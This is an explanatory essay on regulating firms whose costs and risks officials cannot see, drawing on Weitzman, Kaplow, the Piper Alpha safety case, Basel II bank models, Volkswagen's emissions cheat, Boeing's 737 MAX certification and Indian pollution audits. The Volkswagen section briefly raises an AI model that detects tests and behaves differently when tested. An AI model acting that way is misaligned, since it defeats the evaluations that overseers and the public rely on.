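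According to *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, an interest group also has more power when it benefits from Congress being uninformed than when it benefits from Congress being informed, because officials can hide evidence but cannot fabricate it.

The model provides an argument for crude rules. A fixed price of $8 leaves a low-cost company with $48, which is more than the menu does. But no official's report can change that price, so the company has no reason to win officials over. A legislature that distrusts its agency might reasonably accept the loss, though the company could still lobby the legislature. Laffont and Tirole brought this work together in their 1993 book, *A Theory of Incentives in Procurement and Regulation*.

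### A price on harm or a limit on it

Some years before these menus, Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compared two simpler instruments. A government can order a firm to cut its emissions by a set amount, or tax each unit of pollution and let the firm decide how much to cut. In principle, an official needs the same information to choose the right tax as to choose the right cut, and with full information the two would have the same effect.

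Weitzman assumed that officials can only estimate the cost of clean-up, which he saw mainly as an "information gap". Even a firm's engineers do not know in advance the cheapest method for every level of clean-up, but the firm can find out by trying once it has a limit or a tax to respond to. A limit fixes the amount of clean-up but leaves its cost uncertain. If there is a tax instead, the firm keeps cleaning up until one more unit would cost more than the tax, so the amount depends on costs that officials do not know.

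His formula gives the expected advantage of the tax over the limit, in money:

Δ = σ² (B″ + C″) / (2 C″²)

- σ² (sigma squared) is the average squared error in the officials' estimate of what one more unit of clean-up costs.
- C″ is the amount by which the cost of one more unit rises as the firm cleans up more.
- B″ is the corresponding change in the benefit of one more unit. It is negative, because each further unit does less good than the one before.

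Everything else in the formula is positive, so Δ has the same sign as B″ + C″. The limit is better if the benefit of one more unit falls faster than its cost rises.

Suppose officials expect the best amount of clean-up to be 10 units, at which point one more unit would cost $20 and do $20 worth of good. With each unit, the benefit of one more falls by $6 and the cost rises by $2. Their estimate of this cost is equally likely to be $4 too low or $4 too high, so σ² is 16. Then Δ = 16 × (−6 + 2) / (2 × 4) = −8, so the tax is $8 worse than the limit.

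If cleanup costs $4 a unit more than officials expected, a firm facing a $20 tax stops at 8 units instead of 10. It saves $44, but the public loses benefits worth $52. If cleanup costs $4 a unit less than expected, the firm goes on to 12 units and spends an extra $36 for benefits worth only $28. Had the benefit of each further unit fallen by $1 instead of $6, Δ would have been +2, and the tax would have been better than a fixed requirement of 10 units.

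Clean-up brings diminishing benefits when each extra unit of pollution does more harm than the last. If that harm rises steeply, a small shortfall in clean-up does great damage, so the amount of clean-up should not be left to vary with the firm's costs. Weitzman gives the example of a river that a little more pollution would make unfit for swimming. He also describes an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price for flights would find the cheapest planes, but too few might come. But when each unit of pollution does about the same harm, a tax equal to that harm is right whatever the firm's costs turn out to be.

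The officials' uncertainty about the benefits drops out of the formula because it makes both instruments worse by the same amount, unless it is related to the uncertainty about costs. Not knowing how bad a harm is therefore gives officials no reason by itself to prefer a limit to a tax, though it may lead them to set either at a badly wrong level. To choose between them, officials need to know how steeply the harm rises, which may be just as hard to find out. Weitzman suspected that planners unsure of the curves would often prefer limits, because a price can go disastrously wrong in more situations.

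Taxes gain an advantage when many firms have unrelated costs. Under a tax, firms that can clean up cheaply do more and the others do less, without officials having to know which is which. But if the firms all use similar technology, their costs tend to move together, and the comparison is close to the one for a single firm.

Weitzman also mentions practical considerations that the formula omits. A tax per unit of pollution would be difficult to collect from an open mine, because an official can hardly measure how much seeps into the ground but can easily check whether the mine has installed particular equipment. He also notes that an executive agency might set the price while a legislature sets the quantity. The price would then be easier to adjust, but the agency might be more likely to give in to special interests.

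In *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, Weitzman (2019) extended the model to several governments whose pollution affects one another. When their uncertainties are independent, each government should still choose between a tax and a limit by comparing its own two slopes.

### Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards

A tax rate and an emission limit are both rules. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Kaplow (1992) asked when it is worth settling a law's content in advance, as a rule does, instead of leaving it to a judge or official, as a standard does. A rule usually costs more to create than a standard because someone has to investigate the subject first. But a standard costs more to use, because firms need more advice to work out what it requires and the judge or official has to work it out again afterwards.

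Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time someone uses it, while a standard costs 10 to write and 5 per use. The standard is cheaper in total through 22 uses (120 against 122), and the rule is cheaper from the 23rd use on (123 against 125). Rules are therefore worth writing for traffic, where millions of drivers apply the law every day, but not for a situation that comes up twice a decade.

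A rule can lose its cost advantage if the legislature has to rewrite it. Over 60 uses, a rule that lasts throughout costs 160 and a standard costs 310. If the legislature has to rewrite the rule once, at the full cost of 100, the rule costs 260 and is still cheaper. If it has to do so twice, the rule costs 360 and the standard is cheaper. The result depends on how many times each version is used before it goes out of date. In this example, a version needs at least 23 uses to be cheaper than a standard.

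The legislature could save money by leaving an outdated rule in place, as Congress largely did with the Delaney clause, but the rule would then lead to wrong decisions, and this arithmetic doesn't include the harm they do.

A standard can also become cheaper to apply if courts follow their earlier decisions, because each case makes the next one easier to decide and the standard gradually turns into a rule. This works best when the facts stay the same, since precedents in a fast-changing industry go out of date just as statutes do.

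Kaplow shows that how detailed to make a law is a separate choice from whether to make it a rule or a standard. A legislature can write a detailed rule, with a different limit for every substance and use, and a judge can apply a standard by looking at only one or two facts. Critics often complain that rules catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct, which is partly an objection to simple rules. A detailed rule avoids some of these errors, but someone has to acquire the knowledge for every detail before the law takes effect, including details that may never matter.

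On this arithmetic, standards seem better suited than rules to frontier AI. A few developers, each releasing a few major models a year, will use a law far less often than motorists use a speed limit, and technical change may force frequent revisions. But the cost of 5 per use assumes that an official can get the knowledge needed to decide a case for that amount. If the official has to hire specialists whom the developers also want, the cost could be many times higher. The official may also have to rely on what the firm reports. If an official judges whether a price is "reasonable" by asking the town's supplier for its cost, a supplier whose cost is $4 will report $8.

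### What the models assume

In the menu models, the firm knows its own type. If the firm does not know it either, a menu can do harm. Suppose the town's supplier must choose a contract before learning whether its cost will be $4 or $8. Its expected cost is $6, so it expects to make $16 on the 8-unit contract and nothing on the 16-unit one. It always takes the 8-unit contract, and customers get $64, less than the $72 from the fixed price. The regulator learns nothing about the company's cost from this choice, because the company does not know it either. Customers would do much better with a fixed price of $6, which would yield $98, provided the company had to keep supplying even if its cost turned out to be $8.

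The models also assume that the regulator knows the range of possibilities and how likely each one is. Armstrong and Sappington describe the regulator as "well informed about the structure of the regulatory environment" and as knowing exactly how its knowledge is limited. If the supplier's cost were $9, which the regulator thought impossible, the company would lose money on either contract, so it would refuse both and customers would get nothing.

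Even a mistake about the probabilities is costly. If three companies in four have low costs, the best policy is to drop the 8-unit contract, pay for 16 units at cost, and go without supply when the cost is high. This yields $96 on average, while the menu designed for equal chances would yield $88. A regulator must therefore know a good deal about an industry to design a contract for a firm whose costs it doesn't know.

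These models also assume that the regulator makes an offer the firm can only accept or reject. Armstrong and Sappington say economists adopt this assumption for convenience. It requires the regulator to be willing to do without the firm. A firm that doubts the regulator is willing, as the big carmakers had reason to in 1973, can refuse the first offer and wait for a better one.

Finally, someone has to be able to measure the outcome. Anyone can count the town's 16 units. The government can see that the bridge stands, but it may not be able to tell whether the contractor saved money by using weaker steel. A flat payment gives managers the strongest reason to cut waste, but it gives them an equally strong reason to cut quality that the government cannot see. The firm must also be able to pay for the harm it causes. A company worth $10 billion cannot pay a penalty of $100 billion, so if its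 product might do that much damage, even a tax set at the right level will not make it take full account of the risk.

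## Rules that rely on the firm's own tests and models, 1988 to 2020

In the economists' models, the regulator sets the terms and the firm chooses among them. Some governments went further and gave firms much of the technical work. An oil company would write the argument that its platform was safe, a bank would calculate how risky its loans were, and an aircraft maker's employees would check its designs on the government's behalf. Officials would review the results, which ought to take less knowledge than doing the work.

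### Piper Alpha and the safety case

On 6 July 1988, a gas explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by the American company Occidental, and killed 167 men. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in November 1990. The Energy Secretary, John Wakeham, told Parliament that Cullen had found failures of communication and weak management control (Hansard, 1990).

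According to Energy Voice, Cullen said in 2018 that Occidental's managers had reports warning that a major fire would be "almost impossible to fight", but failed to accept the danger.

The government had some warning too. The platform's permit system, which was supposed to tell each shift what work was under way, had broken down in an earlier accident. The Department of Energy had investigated, and a court had fined Occidental. The department's inspectors also visited Piper Alpha regularly and found faults, but Cullen called the inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use as a test of safety" (Los Angeles Times, 1990). The inspectors had paid too little attention to how the company managed safety.

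There were also few inspectors. The opposition said that eight full-time field inspectors had covered 217 installations in 1988. Wakeham did not confirm this, but replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980 and that the department had raised their pay by 23 per cent because it faced stiff competition for their skills.

Cullen recommended that every operator write a safety case, a document arguing that its installation is safe, and that broad goals replace most detailed regulations. Britain adopted the safety case requirement in 1992. An operator had to identify every hazard that could cause a major accident and show that it had reduced the risks to the lowest level "reasonably practicable". *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992), by the head of the new offshore regulator, explains that a company could weigh a risk against the cost and trouble of avoiding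 it, but had to prove that it had done enough. This made the law a standard, since its requirements for a particular platform were not settled until the operator wrote the case and officials judged it.

The regulator, a division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), also had to formally accept each case, whereas chemical plants on land only had to report certain information about their hazards. Barrell thought it would be inconsistent to make offshore companies demonstrate that they were safe without having the regulator decide whether they had succeeded.

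The division needed many staff to make these decisions. It had about 100 in April 1991 and 226 a year later, and was aiming for about 400 by 1994. The government planned to raise the division's budget from £13 million to £35 million. Some of this growth made up for earlier neglect, but using the operators' knowledge clearly did not let the government manage with less of its own.

The companies submitted all 216 cases for existing installations on time. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that by March 1995 officials had sent them 588 notes about problems that would or might prevent acceptance. In a small sample of cases, about 10 per cent of the notes led to engineering work or a significant change in management, and the rest led to a clearer argument or more information. The changes cost up to about £8 million, and one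 owner withdrew its drilling rig from the British market. HSE suggested that companies had also made improvements before submitting, because they knew that officials would read the case closely. This is plausible, but HSE could not measure it.

The evaluation also predicted that deaths on 13 installations would fall by about 70 per cent, from an expected 4 a year to 1.19, once the companies had finished the work they planned. But the companies and their contractors had calculated the risks themselves, and three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the reduction. HSE acknowledged that some of the reduction would have happened without the new rules. Of 21 companies in a survey, nine said that the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and most of the others credited Cullen's report.

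A safety case also describes what a company intends to do, so someone still has to check that the company does it. In *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered by free market philosophy*, Woolfson, an academic critic, reported that government inspectors had found serious maintenance shortfalls on Piper Bravo, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha.

### When a firm should write its own plan

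The safety case is a management-based rule, because it makes the firm write and follow its own plan. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) explains when such rules make sense. If officials can easily measure the harm, they can set a limit and let firms decide how to meet it. If firms are much alike and their technology is stable, officials can study the problem once and prescribe a method for everyone. Management-based rules are most useful where officials can do neither. This was the case for offshore platforms, which ranged from gas platforms that were usually empty to structures with more than 200 people on board. Disasters were also too rare for officials to judge a platform by its record.

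Coglianese and Lazer's examples include meat inspection. American inspectors used to look at carcasses and smell them, which does not reveal most bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to analyse the hazards at every stage and find the points where they could control them. A plant that cooks meat might choose the oven as a control point, set a minimum temperature and record the temperature of each batch. Inspectors can read the plan and records and take samples, but the plant doesn't need their approval before it starts. Massachusetts required even less from users of toxic chemicals, who had to write a plan for reducing their use but did not have to carry it out.

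The argument for such rules is that a firm can usually find out how to make its operations safe more cheaply than the government can. But Coglianese and Lazer point out that the firm may have little reason to spend money on other people's safety, or to share what it knows. The rules suit cases where officials cannot measure the harm and every firm is different, but they are hard to enforce in those cases because officials have little to compare a firm's plan with. Evidence on how well the approach worked was thin, and Coglianese and Nash (2006) still found relatively few empirical studies of it.

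### German banks and their own risk models

Banking offers a better test, because a bank's predictions about its loans eventually turn out right or wrong. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. Banks generally prefer to hold less of it. Basel I, an international agreement of 1988, sorted loans into a few broad groups and set a fixed capital requirement for each. A loan to a safe company could require the same capital as a loan to a risky one, so banks had a reason to choose the risky loan, which paid more interest.

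Basel II, which took effect in 2007, let banks use their own models instead. The bank estimated each borrower's probability of default within a year, and a formula converted this estimate into a risk weight, the percentage of the loan that counted in the capital requirement. At the basic requirement of 8 per cent, a €1 million loan with a weight of 60 per cent needed €48,000 of capital, and one with a weight of 50 per cent needed €40,000.

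*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares German banks' estimates with what happened to the borrowers from 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the data adopted the new method, but these were the largest and made about half the loans. Each moved its loans over in stages as supervisors approved its models, so for several years a bank's estimates affected its capital for some loans but not for others.

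| Loans by the 45 banks, 2008 to 2012 | Estimate did not affect capital | Estimate affected capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted default rate | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 1.9% to 2.6% | 2.1% to 3.0% |
| Average risk weight under the new formula | 59% | 49% |
| Average interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

The banks predicted fewer defaults on loans where a low prediction reduced the capital they had to hold, but those loans defaulted more often. Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 per cent, if the estimates had matched actual defaults.

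The financial crisis cannot easily explain this gap, which appeared in every year, including the recovery. The banks' predictions for their other loans were about right or slightly too pessimistic. Behn and colleagues also compared two banks' estimates of the chance that the same company would default, when only one of the banks had moved its loan to the new method. The estimate was 22 to 29 per cent lower at the bank whose capital requirement depended on it, which cut the requirement for a typical borrower by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent. The bias was also larger at banks that were short of capital.

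This does not mean that the banks falsified their figures, and Behn and colleagues say their study is not about outright fraud. When an existing loan moved to the new method, the bank did not lower its estimate. Banks underestimated risk more on new lending. Compared with predictions for loans made in the year before the reform, predictions for loans made in the year after it were too low by about a further 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. One possible reason is that a bank had less incentive to record bad news that its model did not already include, such as a loan officer's doubts about a manager.

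The banks seem to have had some idea of the true risk, since they charged higher interest on the loans they rated safer. This evidence is weaker because the researchers had to work out the interest rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

In Baron and Myerson's menu, a company that claimed to have high costs had to accept a smaller contract, so it gained nothing by lying. Under Basel II, by contrast, a bank that gave a lower risk estimate held less capital against the same loan and gave up nothing in return, unless a supervisor objected. Supervisors required a bank to have used a model for at least three years before they approved it, and to validate it every year afterwards. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and supervisors did not have the staff to examine them all at once.

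The study's loan data came from the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, which had collected them as a supervisor, so officials already held the figures that revealed the bias. A later agreement, Basel III, restricted banks' choices in building models and limited how far a model could reduce the capital they had to hold. This brought back part of the fixed rule as a check on the models.

### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

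Like the American carmakers after 1970, Volkswagen was subject to a numerical performance rule. Its cars' emissions had to stay below a limit on a standard laboratory test, and the limit for nitrogen oxides from its diesel cars was 0.07 grams per mile. Carmakers ran most of the tests themselves and sent the results to the EPA, which repeated some of them in its own laboratory.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. Diesels in Europe were known to be dirtier on the road than in the laboratory, but the group expected American models to do better because they had to meet stricter limits. In 2013 the engineers put portable instruments in two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them around California, taking one car to Seattle and back. California's regulator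 also let them use its laboratory, where both Volkswagens passed. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, while the BMW mostly stayed within it.

Volkswagen had written software that recognised official test conditions and fully turned on the emission controls only then. When the EPA and the Californian regulator asked about the results, the company blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled about half a million cars to update them. California tested the updated cars and found they still emitted too much. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after both agencies had said they would not approve its diesel models for 2016. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

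The EPA had missed the discrepancy because it repeated the standard test, which could only confirm the company's result. The agency owned portable instruments but used them mainly on heavy trucks, whose engine makers it had caught in a similar evasion in the 1990s. In 2011, a European Commission laboratory published road measurements showing that diesel cars' emissions were well above the limits, but no government brought a case. Officials could have found the discrepancy at little cost, since a small university team did so with three cars. Within days of Volkswagen's admission, the EPA told carmakers that it would add tests under conditions they could not predict.

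Volkswagen's engineers knew what the software did, so regulators could eventually force the company to explain it. Rost describes the problem of an AI model that behaves differently when it detects a test. That would be harder to deal with, because the developer might not know the model was doing it.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new airliner meets American safety rules before the plane can carry passengers. For decades the FAA has authorised manufacturers' employees to do some of this work. From 2009 Boeing had its own unit for this, with about 1,500 people who acted for the FAA while Boeing paid them. A few dozen FAA officials oversaw the unit.

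The FAA certified the 737 MAX, the twelfth version of an aircraft from the 1960s, in March 2017. In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The following March an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after six minutes, killing 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On both flights the sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, and MCAS kept pushing it down.

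The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames wrong technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The Democratic majority's staff wrote the report, but other official inquiries found many of the same faults.

Boeing kept important facts from the FAA. The committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In 2017 Boeing learned that an alert meant to show when the two sensors gave different readings did not work on most MAX aircraft, but it did not tell the FAA or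 the airlines until after the first crash.

Boeing's engineers also misjudged the danger. They assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would recognise the fault and react within about four seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots reacted to the nose movement alone, without the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. If Boeing had handed over its whole safety assessment, the FAA would have received the same mistaken assumption. But someone might have questioned it if the simulator result from 2012 had not been hidden.

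The FAA had other information that it failed to use. During development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful and extended it to low speeds. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, FAA flight-test staff knew of the extension, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided what training pilots needed did not. In 2016 those training officials agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently, partly because the information had arrived in fragments. Even an official who received every document might not have understood the system unless someone had the job of combining the information.

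After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash came about three months after the estimate. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, the committee also found that the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts. More disclosure or more engineers would not have helped if managers were unwilling to act on what they were told.

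Penalties for hiding information and protection for whistleblowers can discourage concealment. They do little about honest mistakes, which someone outside the design team is more likely to find by running a different test. An agency also needs staff who can understand the results and have the authority to stop the project. Occidental's managers misjudged the risk of fire, and Volkswagen concealed its emissions. At Boeing there was both misjudgment and concealment, and the FAA was poorly placed to notice either.

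In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who replied reported potential undue pressure. These employees depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion, a conflict of interest that researchers have since studied in experiments on who pays the auditor.

### The case for delegation

The FAA's best defence of delegation was that it could not do all the work itself. In March 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told Congress that ending the practice would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. The agency had an interest in defending its methods, but the difficulty was real. Much certification work is routine checking of thousands of parts. The people designing an aircraft usually know it best, and an engineer who leaves to review other people's designs may gradually fall behind. Recruitment would also have been difficult,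 as the British offshore inspectorate had found when it tried to fill a few dozen posts.

Delegation had also coincided with a very good safety record. Between March 2009 and the end of 2018, American airlines had a single passenger death in an accident. Pilot training, air traffic control and better engines also contributed, so the record does not show how much delegation helped or harmed, but it does make it hard to argue that delegation must lead to disaster.

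But the FAA had to know which work it could safely delegate. Boeing had presented MCAS as a modest change to an existing system, and the agency understood little about it and left most of the checking to Boeing. It is sensible to have government engineers check the dangerous parts and to delegate the routine ones, but officials cannot do this if they rely on the manufacturer to tell them which parts are dangerous.

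In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but tightened it. The FAA had to approve the people a manufacturer chose to act on the agency's behalf, and manufacturers had to disclose more about safety-critical systems. Before delegating approval of a critical new design feature, the agency also had to check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots would react, which required its own specialists in pilot behavior.

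## Field studies of auditors and inspectors' discretion, 2009 to 2021

Auditors hired and paid by the factories they audit have much the same conflict of interest as the Boeing employees who checked aircraft for the FAA. Two experiments in India and two statistical studies in the United States measured how people in such positions behave. These four studies also provide some of the best evidence on whether officials do better following a fixed rule or using their own judgement.

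### Who pays the auditor

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat must keep their smoke and wastewater within numerical limits, which the Gujarat Pollution Control Board enforces at about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court tried to make up for weak inspections by requiring the more polluting plants to file a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution and sends a report to the plant and the board. The plant chooses and pays the auditor.

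According to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the board, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. The board gave the reports only a cursory review. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished because the board ignored them, but lost.

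The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, during the audit years 2009 and 2010. The researchers picked about half of the plants at random for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
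- Staff from engineering colleges measured a random 20 per cent of the readings again, without warning and usually within two weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Each part makes up for a weakness in the others. Without the checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants chose their own auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business.

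To find out how often auditors lied under the old system, the colleges also made surprise measurements at some of those plants near the end of the second year. The most striking results were for dust from boiler chimneys, where auditors reported that 93 per cent of the plants under the old system were within the limit, but the colleges found that 59 per cent were above it. The auditors' figures also clustered just below the limit.

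| Dust readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit | In auditors' reports | In the colleges' checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old system | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

The colleges' readings did not cluster in this way, as they would have if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply. The auditors also reported fewer very clean plants than the colleges found. This suggests that many auditors wrote down a safe number without measuring, which was cheaper.

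Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limits. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The experiment tested the four parts together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but this evidence is weaker because it depends on a comparison over time.

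About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

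Plants only slightly above the limits probably did so little because the board rarely penalised them severely. When its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in under 10 per cent of cases. For readings above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 per cent. The written limit was the same for every plant, but officials used their discretion to enforce a much looser one, and honest reports changed a plant's behaviour only where officials were likely to act on them.

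A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the average reduction. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. About 30 per cent of plants filed no audit in a given year, and the new system barely changed that share. The experiment lasted only two years, and under a permanent system the people checking the auditors might eventually collude with them. Duflo and colleagues put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

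### Which plants to inspect

Alongside the audit experiment, the same researchers tested whether more government inspections would help (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). They doubled the inspection rate at a group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. This brought inspections up to the official minimum, so the experiment partly tested what happens when officials obey a fixed rule on how often to visit.

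Duflo and colleagues found in a working paper on the experiment that these plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking the limits. But the regulator was no more likely to discover extreme polluters, such as plants emitting five times the limit, and compliance rose only slightly.

The extra visits did so little because officials already concentrated on the plants they thought were worst. Half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while the ones officials expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. A randomly assigned inspector usually arrived at a plant that was fairly clean or not dirty enough for officials to punish severely.

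To estimate what the officials knew, the researchers built a model in which the regulator has an imperfect signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where it expects the largest clean-up. They combined the experiment with records of about 10,000 interactions between plants and the regulator. Ordinary records cannot show what would have happened at plants that officials decided not to visit, but the random inspections filled part of this gap. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated in the working paper that an average inspection in the group with extra visits imposed about half the cost on plants of an average inspection in the other group. If officials had been guessing, the visits they chose would have had about the same effect as random ones.

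In the published version, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by officials led to three times as much clean-up as the same number of random inspections would have. They also conclude that officials had poor information about pollution. An invented example shows how both findings can be true. If 5 plants in 100 are extreme polluters and inspectors can visit 20, random visits would find one extreme polluter on average. Officials whose hunches lead them to three would do three times as well but still miss two.

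The threefold figure comes from a simulation using the model. The experiment added random inspections to the ones officials chose and never took away their discretion. The simulation also relies on the assumption that officials choose which plants to inspect in order to reduce pollution.

Random checks were much more useful in the audit experiment, probably because they tested the auditors. Only a few dozen audit firms covered hundreds of plants, so a surprise measurement at one plant gave a firm a reason to be careful at every plant it audited. A random factory inspection mainly gives information about that factory.

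### Penalties for California's sewage plants

Once officials find a violation, they may also have discretion over the penalty. Kang and Silveira (2021), in *Understanding Disparities in Punishment*, estimated what would happen if California's regional water boards lost some of that discretion. They used records from 2000 to 2014 on 228 plants that treat household sewage, nearly all run by local governments. The plants report their own discharges, and self-reports were the source of 95 per cent of recorded violations among all dischargers in the state. Frequent inspections and criminal penalties for lying help keep the reports honest.

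California already had a fixed rule that set a minimum penalty of $3,000 for each serious or repeated violation. But within four years the boards had penalised only 42 per cent of the violations from 2000 to 2002 that this rule covered. Staff had been typing paper reports into a computer. In 2005 and 2006 the state introduced electronic reporting and created a central office to support enforcement, and the share of violations that led to a penalty then doubled. The minimum penalty required little judgement from officials, but they still needed the time and staff to impose it.

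Boards may charge more than the minimum after considering factors such as the harm, the plant's intentions and its ability to pay, so similar violations can lead to different penalties. These differences might reflect knowledge of the plants or the priorities of whichever board is in charge.

Tailored penalties are useful when plants have different costs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that preventing a violation costs one plant $1,000 and another $4,000. A $1,500 penalty would make the first plant take care, but the second needs a penalty above $4,000. A single penalty of $4,500 would work on both. Some violations happen despite good care, though, and the board would then have to collect $4,500 from the first plant when $1,500 would have been enough to deter it. If imposing penalties is expensive or politically difficult, the larger penalty wastes effort.

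In Kang and Silveira's model, each plant knows its own cost of compliance, but the board knows only the probability of each possible cost, much as in Baron and Myerson's model of a monopolist. The board sets penalties to minimise the sum of the plants' compliance costs, the harm from pollution as the board sees it, and the cost of imposing the penalties.

The researchers inferred the plants' costs from how violations changed when enforcement became stricter, assuming that the costs had stayed the same. They then inferred each board's priorities, assuming that it had chosen the penalties that best served them. With these estimates, they could simulate other policies.

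| Simulated policy | Violations | Average penalties |
|---|---|---|
| One penalty schedule for all plants | 6% lower | 1% higher |
| A fixed amount per violation, set separately for each plant | 6% lower | 16% higher |
| Boards that can impose penalties at no cost to themselves | 23% lower | 49% higher |
| A very strict board for every plant | 51% lower | 77% higher |

The single schedule looks quite good in this table, since violations fall and the small rise in penalties could be due to chance. Kang and Silveira object that violations would become more common at large plants and at those the boards consider a high threat to water quality. They also found a tailored schedule that would reduce violations by the same 6 per cent with about 2.5 per cent less in penalties, a modest saving.

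The simulation's assumptions also favor the fixed rule. Whoever writes the single schedule is assumed to know the likely costs of every plant and to choose the best schedule for all of them together, whereas a legislature would probably know less.

A fixed penalty per violation does worse because the boards now charge more for each violation when a plant has many, which puts the most pressure on plants with high compliance costs. With a fixed penalty, the boards would have to impose about 10 per cent more in penalties to keep violations at their existing level.

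Kang and Silveira conclude that most of the variation in penalties comes from differences in the plants' costs. If every plant faced a board with the same typical priorities, the spread of penalties would shrink by only about 11 per cent, and the estimate is so imprecise that the true change could be zero.

The argument for discretion depends heavily on how costly penalties are to impose. The model implies that each additional dollar of penalty cost a typical board the equivalent of 86 cents before 2006 and about 20 cents afterwards. Staff costs, where the boards recorded them, averaged only 1.5 cents per dollar. The rest may include political difficulties or reluctance to punish local governments. Using discretion to avoid this cost is sensible if it is a real cost to the public, but if officials just want to avoid conflict, discretion may serve them better than it serves the public.

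Kang and Silveira could not separate these explanations, so they simulated a board that cares a great deal about pollution and bears only the recorded staff costs. Violations fell by about half in the simulation. They treat this drop as an upper limit on the number of violations that could be due to officials' private interests.

The boards also acted as if a violation in a richer county was about 47 per cent more harmful than one in a poorer county. Kang and Silveira suggest that this difference reflects what local residents want. People in poorer counties may also get less protection under the same law as a result.

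### One bank, two supervisors

Only one board oversaw each Californian plant, so Kang and Silveira needed a model to separate the board's priorities from the plant's circumstances. American banking offers a more direct comparison, because state and federal supervisors take turns examining the same state-chartered banks on a schedule fixed by law. Both apply the same rules and rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

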